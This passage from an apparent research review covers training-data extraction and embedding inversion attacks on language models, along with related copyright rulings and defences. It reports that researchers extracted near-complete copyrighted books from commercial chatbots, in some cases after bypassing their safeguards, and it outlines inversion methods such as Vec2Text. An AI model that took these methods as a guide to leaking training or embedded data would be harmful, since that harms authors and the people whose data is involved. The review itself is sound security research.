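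Reference 67, Song and Shmatikov's audit, appears in a list of membership attacks. It also appears beside two papers by Vitaly Feldman to support the point that differential privacy makes models miss rare patterns in their data. This point fits the audit's finding about rare words. Reference 66, Song and Raghunathan's paper on embeddings, is one of several earlier examples of extraction from small models in artificial conditions.

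Carlini and colleagues do not cite the planted-data paper or the later paper on overlearning. Their work resembles the planted-data paper more than any other by Song, since both recover whole training examples. However, the only documented link between the two is *The Secret Sharer*, which uses the planted-data paper as a contrast. The clearest influence on their work is the 2017 paper on membership inference.

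### Larger models and whole books

Later researchers turned extraction into a routine measurement. As Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extracting books from production language models*, researchers typically take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. Carlini and colleagues used this test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). They found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. That year, Nasr and colleagues recovered verbatim training data from ChatGPT despite its safeguards.

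Cooper and colleagues (2025) extended extraction from short passages to books. They found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized some copyrighted books so thoroughly that a short opening prompt was enough to recover nearly the whole text.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to prevent this. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four chatbots, which newer models have since superseded. The researchers counted only long runs of nearly verbatim text. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

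| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The figures do not rank the four models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and reported single runs. They also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the text, but they obtained almost the full text of two books, both from Claude.

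### Average and worst-case memorization

These results are compatible with the low AUCs of membership tests on large models, because extraction depends on exceptional texts, which have little effect on the AUC if they are rare. Suppose a model has memorized one training passage in a thousand perfectly and learned nothing specific from the rest. A membership test would recognize the memorized passages and guess on all others, so its AUC would be 0.5005. If the training data held a billion passages, an attacker could still hope to extract a million of them.

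Estimates of capacity also suggest that models retain little of most training text. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest GPT-2 could hold roughly 700 megabytes, less than a fiftieth of its 40 gigabytes of training text. Song's malicious code stored 22 bits in each parameter, but only by overwriting digits that the model did not need, so that figure is a poor guide to how much a model retains from ordinary training.

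A low average should therefore not reassure people whose text is one of the exceptions. Carlini and colleagues made this the central lesson of their GPT-2 work, where a few training examples had unusually low losses even though the average training loss was close to that on new text. Repetition explains many of these cases, such as the Reddit links, and probably the famous books, which people quote widely online. It does not explain all of them, since a canary that appeared only once in a small dataset reached the maximum exposure after several passes through the data.

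### Memorized text in court

Copyright law gives authors control over copies of their work, so it matters whether a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it. Two European courts gave different answers in November 2025.

The first was the High Court in London, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. The court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its parameters do not store the pictures it learned from. Getty took the copyright claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

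A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics it gives to a user are reproductions under copyright law. An exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of a training dataset, but the court did not extend it to training itself. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

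In the Munich case, a user could obtain the lyrics simply by asking for a song's text by its title, and the court considered them too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. The court also relied on computer-science literature to accept that training data can remain in a model's parameters, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. Research on memorization therefore influenced the ruling, but this does not show that the court relied on Song's papers in particular.

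The same court went further in July 2026, when it ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA, as Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges heard academic research on extracting training data and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. This reasoning contradicts the London judgment, although the cases concern different models and laws.

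An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. That question is about a model's output, so a court can answer it without deciding whether the model's parameters are a copy.

American courts have so far focused on whether training is fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) points out that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case authors brought over the Llama models, did not consider whether the parameters are copies. An expert in that case could not get any of the models to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. Ahmed and colleagues add that the authors who sued Anthropic also lacked convincing evidence that its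 models could reproduce their work. Cooper's results on Llama 3.1 70B suggest that such evidence depends heavily on which books and models experts test and how they prompt the models.

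## What internal representations and embeddings reveal

Congzheng Song's papers on overlearning and embeddings mostly concern leaks about the text or pictures a trained model is given to process, whereas training-data extraction recovers text the model learned from. A defence against one kind of leak may do nothing about the other. Song and Raghunathan note, for example, that differential privacy protects training records but does not stop an attacker from inferring sensitive attributes from the model's internal representations.

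Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer gives the answer. Some systems run the early layers on a person's phone and send only a representation to a server, so that the server never receives the photo or message itself. This protects privacy only if the representation contains little beyond what the task needs.

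### Overlearning

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Song and Shmatikov found that a model trained for one task also learned to recognize sensitive attributes that the task did not require, and that its representations contained this information. They called this overlearning.

In their test, the attacker sees a representation but not the input. The attacker runs the model on other examples with known attributes, such as faces labelled by race, and trains a second classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. The attacker has half as many examples as there are in the model's training set. The table compares this attack with always guessing the most common answer.

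| Model's task | Attribute inferred | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score of a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |

Race is the clearest case, because race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the photos. Identity is less clear, because knowing who a person is usually means knowing their gender too. But knowing the gender could at most double the success of guessing, to 2.8 percent, far below 33.7 percent.

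Song and Shmatikov compared a gender classifier with a model trained to recognize a sensitive attribute and found that the two models' early layers had learned very similar features. They suspect that varied training data leads a network to learn general features that serve many purposes.

People can exploit this by repurposing a model, which means keeping its early layers, attaching new ones and training the result on a small labelled set. Song and Shmatikov used a set one-fiftieth the size of the original training data to turn the model that predicted tweet authors' ages into one that identified the authors. It was 13 percentage points more accurate than a model trained from scratch on the same small set. The gain reached 15 points for identifying faces. The results on medical records show no consistent gain, although Song and Shmatikov write that repurposed models always did better.

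Song and Shmatikov saw this as a problem for the GDPR, which requires organizations to tell people why they collect data. Nobody can list everything a model has learned or might later help to predict. They therefore argued that regulators should control how people use models rather than what models learn.

Melis, Song and colleagues had earlier found a related leak in joint training, where the shared updates revealed facts about a participant's training data that were unrelated to the task. Song and Shmatikov offered overlearning as a partial explanation, because the updates depend on the model's representations of that data.

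### Attempts to censor an attribute

An obvious remedy is to train the model to hide the attribute, and Song and Shmatikov tested two ways to do it. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the representation, while the main model learns to do its task and make those predictions fail. Information-theoretic censoring penalizes the model for keeping information about the attribute and about the input in general.

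On tweets, adversarial training lowered the attacker's success at identifying authors only from 38.5 to 34.3 percent, while the model's accuracy at predicting age fell from 76.2 to 58.0 percent. Information-theoretic censoring worked better on faces. It cut identification from 33.7 to 10.6 percent and lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by about one point.

Song and Shmatikov then showed that an attacker can partly undo the censoring. The attacker trains a separate model to predict the attribute, then learns to convert censored representations into ones like those the model produces. This raised face identification accuracy from 30.2 to 40.4 percent for representations censored by adversarial training, and from 10.6 to 16.4 percent for those censored by the information-theoretic method.

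Song and Shmatikov concluded that censoring cannot suppress what a model has overlearned, but their results on the indoor-outdoor task are an exception. Information-theoretic censoring cut the attacker's accuracy there from 31.0 to 2.3 percent, close to guessing, and the attempt to undo the censoring raised accuracy only to 3.1 percent. The model lost less than two points on its task.

A harder problem is that censoring needs a list of attributes to hide and training examples that show them. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, the attacker could still tell four races apart with 61 to 62 percent accuracy, about as well as before. Repurposing is also difficult to prevent because it can start from any layer. Censoring the first layer of the face model blocked repurposing, but at the strongest setting it also cut gender accuracy by 45 points.

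### Turning embeddings back into words

Embeddings are representations that people deliberately store and share. For example, a search system can embed every document and query, then return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Song and Raghunathan asked how many words of a sentence an attacker could recover from its embedding.

With white-box access, the attacker searches for words whose embedding matches the target. If Φ is the embedding model and *x*\* the secret sentence, the attacker looks for the sentence *x* that minimizes

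‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*\*)‖².

There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so Song and Raghunathan put a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary at each position. They adjusted the weights step by step to bring the blend's embedding closer to the target embedding, then picked the word with the largest weight at each position. This worked on shallow models but almost completely failed on BERT, a language model with twelve layers.

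For deep models, they first learned a formula that converts the final embedding into an estimate of the average of the sentence's word vectors. They then looked for a few words whose vectors would produce this average. As an invented example, suppose the vectors are (4, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "sat" and (−2, 2) for "ran". An average of (2, 1) is half of "cat" plus half of "sat", so the attacker concludes that the sentence contains those two words. The average is the same in either order, so this method cannot recover word order.

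With black-box access, the attacker embeds many known sentences and trains a network to predict the set of words in each sentence from its embedding. The better version predicts one word at a time, based partly on the words it has already chosen.

Song and Raghunathan tested the attacks on 100,000 sentences from books and measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Their summary figure of 50 to 70 percent of words recovered refers to this score. The black-box attack scored 59.8 on BERT and 74.3 on ALBERT, a related model. Training the attack on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the ALBERT score only to 72.3, so an attacker does not need text similar to the target's.

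They also attacked embeddings from different layers of BERT and ALBERT. Direct search did much worse on higher layers, but the drop was far smaller with the learned conversion. Words therefore remain partly recoverable from a language model's deep internal representations, often called hidden states.

### Authorship, membership and a defence

An embedding can also reveal who wrote a sentence. Given 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, Song and Raghunathan trained a simple classifier to identify the author among 100 to 800 candidates. They counted a result as correct if the right author was in the classifier's top five guesses. The best embeddings gave 1.5 to 3 times the accuracy of earlier methods. These embedding models learn to place neighbouring sentences close together, and neighbouring sentences usually have the same author.

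The embedding models revealed less about their training data. Song and Raghunathan measured membership inference by subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate, so guessing scores zero. The score stayed below 0.1 for pairs of sentences but reached about 0.3 for word sequences built around rare words and for whole books with unusual sentences. Song and Raghunathan had looked at rare words separately because of Song and Shmatikov's earlier audit.

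As a defence, Song and Raghunathan trained embedding models against a simulated attacker, which cut the success of inversion by 30 percent and of author identification by 80 percent. The embeddings became slightly less useful on four standard language tasks, mainly when the goal was to hide words, because an embedding needs information about words to represent meaning. The researchers tested the defence against their own attacks, without the step Song and Shmatikov had developed to undo censoring, so the protection may be weaker than these figures suggest.

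### Recovering sentences in order

Song and Raghunathan left the recovery of word order as an open problem and suggested using language models to solve it. In 2023, Haoran Li, Mingshi Xu and Yangqiu Song (a different researcher from Congzheng Song) did this by training a language model to generate the sentence from its embedding.

In *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025), Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' study and reran the two black-box attacks from 2020 for comparison. The older attacks did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On sentences from Wikipedia, the attack that predicts one word at a time had higher F1 scores than the newer method. But it recovered at most 3 percent of named entities, such as people and places, while the newer method recovered 12 to 17 percent. Counting recovered words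 can therefore exaggerate the harm, because many of them are words like "the" and "is".

Tragoudaras and colleagues also tested whether embeddings leak information about training data. They removed names from sentences that the embedding models had trained on, embedded what was left, and checked whether the attack favoured the original names over substitutes. It did, but they did not repeat the test on sentences outside the training data, so they cannot rule out that the remaining words were enough to suggest the original names.

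*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and Rush, 2023) made the largest advance by introducing Vec2Text, a method that corrects its own guesses.

1. A language model writes a first guess from the target embedding.
2. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target.
3. A second language model uses the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them to write a better version.
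4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps, keeping the versions whose embeddings come closest.

In one example, the method's first guess gave the German artist Nabo Gass's date and place of birth as "11 August 1974 in Erlangen". After three corrections, it recovered the whole sentence, including the correct date and place, 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. It also recovered 89 percent of the full names in short medical notes, where other researchers had replaced patients' real names with invented ones.

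Morris and colleagues describe Song's 2020 paper as preliminary work on the same question and use its word-set attack as a baseline, which recovered no passages exactly. They also write that the paper dealt only with shallow models, but it reported results on BERT and ALBERT too. The new paper is also connected to Song through Shmatikov, Song's doctoral adviser, who co-wrote it.

### Embeddings from an unknown model

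Vec2Text needs to query the model that produced the embeddings, but someone who steals a database may not know which model that was. Jha, Zhang and colleagues, including Shmatikov and Morris, removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by translating embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can use.

The vec2vec method learns to translate embeddings into those of a known model without pairs of embeddings of the same text. Translated embeddings must look like real ones from the known model, translating an embedding there and back must recover the original, and embeddings that were close together must stay close.

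The attacker then runs an inversion method on the translated embeddings. For the best pairs of models, a language model judged that this revealed some information about up to 80 percent of 50 Enron emails, which is a much lower standard than exact recovery. For example, the attack produced "future transactions may await John G" from an email that began "Subject: Trades for 3/1/02" and addressed someone called John.

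The attack also needs a large database. Translation worked almost as well with 50,000 unknown embeddings as with a million, but barely worked with 10,000. Training was unreliable too, and succeeded in only 3 of 15 attempts for one pair of unrelated models. Jha and colleagues cite Song and Raghunathan once, in a list of earlier work on inversion, and build more directly on the methods of Morris and Zhang.

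### Noise and rounding as defences

The owner of a database can protect embeddings by adding a small amount of random noise to each number. When Morris and colleagues tested this at a noise level of 0.01, search quality fell by about 2 percent, while the score for how well the recovered text matched the original's words and phrases fell to 13 percent of its value without noise. With ten times as much noise, search stopped working.

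Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, confirmed the general pattern and tried a simpler defence, rounding each number in the embedding to 8 bits. On five collections, this cut the score for matching phrases from 36–63 out of 100 to 16–27, with almost no change in search quality.

Neither result shows that the defence would stop an attacker who expected it. In both cases, the attack model was trained on exact embeddings, but an attacker could train one on noisy or rounded embeddings instead. The defences also only made the recovered text less accurate, so it could still reveal a document's subject.

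### Whether stored embeddings are as sensitive as text

Morris and colleagues argue that organizations should protect embeddings the way they protect the text itself. This matters because many chatbots and search tools keep embeddings in databases run by other companies. How well the argument holds depends heavily on the length of the text.

The most recent study, Elaasar and Lopes's *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), ran Vec2Text on newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral. It cites Morris and colleagues but not Song. The table shows how often each study recovered a text exactly.

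| Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% | Morris and colleagues |
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 94% | Seputis and colleagues |
| GTR-base | Medical notes, 32 tokens | 26% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web text, about 32 tokens | 60.9% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web text, about 81 tokens | 8.0% | Morris and colleagues |
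| OpenAI 3-small | Health questions and requests, 60–80 characters | 47.4% | Elaasar and Lopes |
| OpenAI 3-small | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 14.4% | Elaasar and Lopes |

The 2026 figures do not show that newer models are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, while Morris and colleagues allowed 50 corrections and kept several. The health texts may also have been easy to recover because many follow set patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of", and none were patient records.

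The attack also depends on training for the right text length. Seputis and colleagues tested a version built for texts of up to 128 tokens on 32-token texts, and it recovered only 4.8 percent of them exactly. It did recover 36 percent of easy passwords and 4 percent of hard ones, although passwords have little meaning for an embedding to represent.

Anyone with a text and the same embedding model can compute the text's embedding, so the embedding can't reveal more to them than the text does. For short texts such as search queries, chat messages and names, it can reveal nearly as much. For longer passages, current attacks usually recover many of the words but not the exact wording, so the claim that embeddings are as sensitive as text overstates what attackers can do now. Treating them as equally sensitive is still a sensible rule for storage, since a database may keep embeddings for years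 while attacks improve.

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the access controls and retention periods suited to the original text. An organization that deletes documents to reduce the personal data it holds may still be storing much of that data if it keeps their embeddings.
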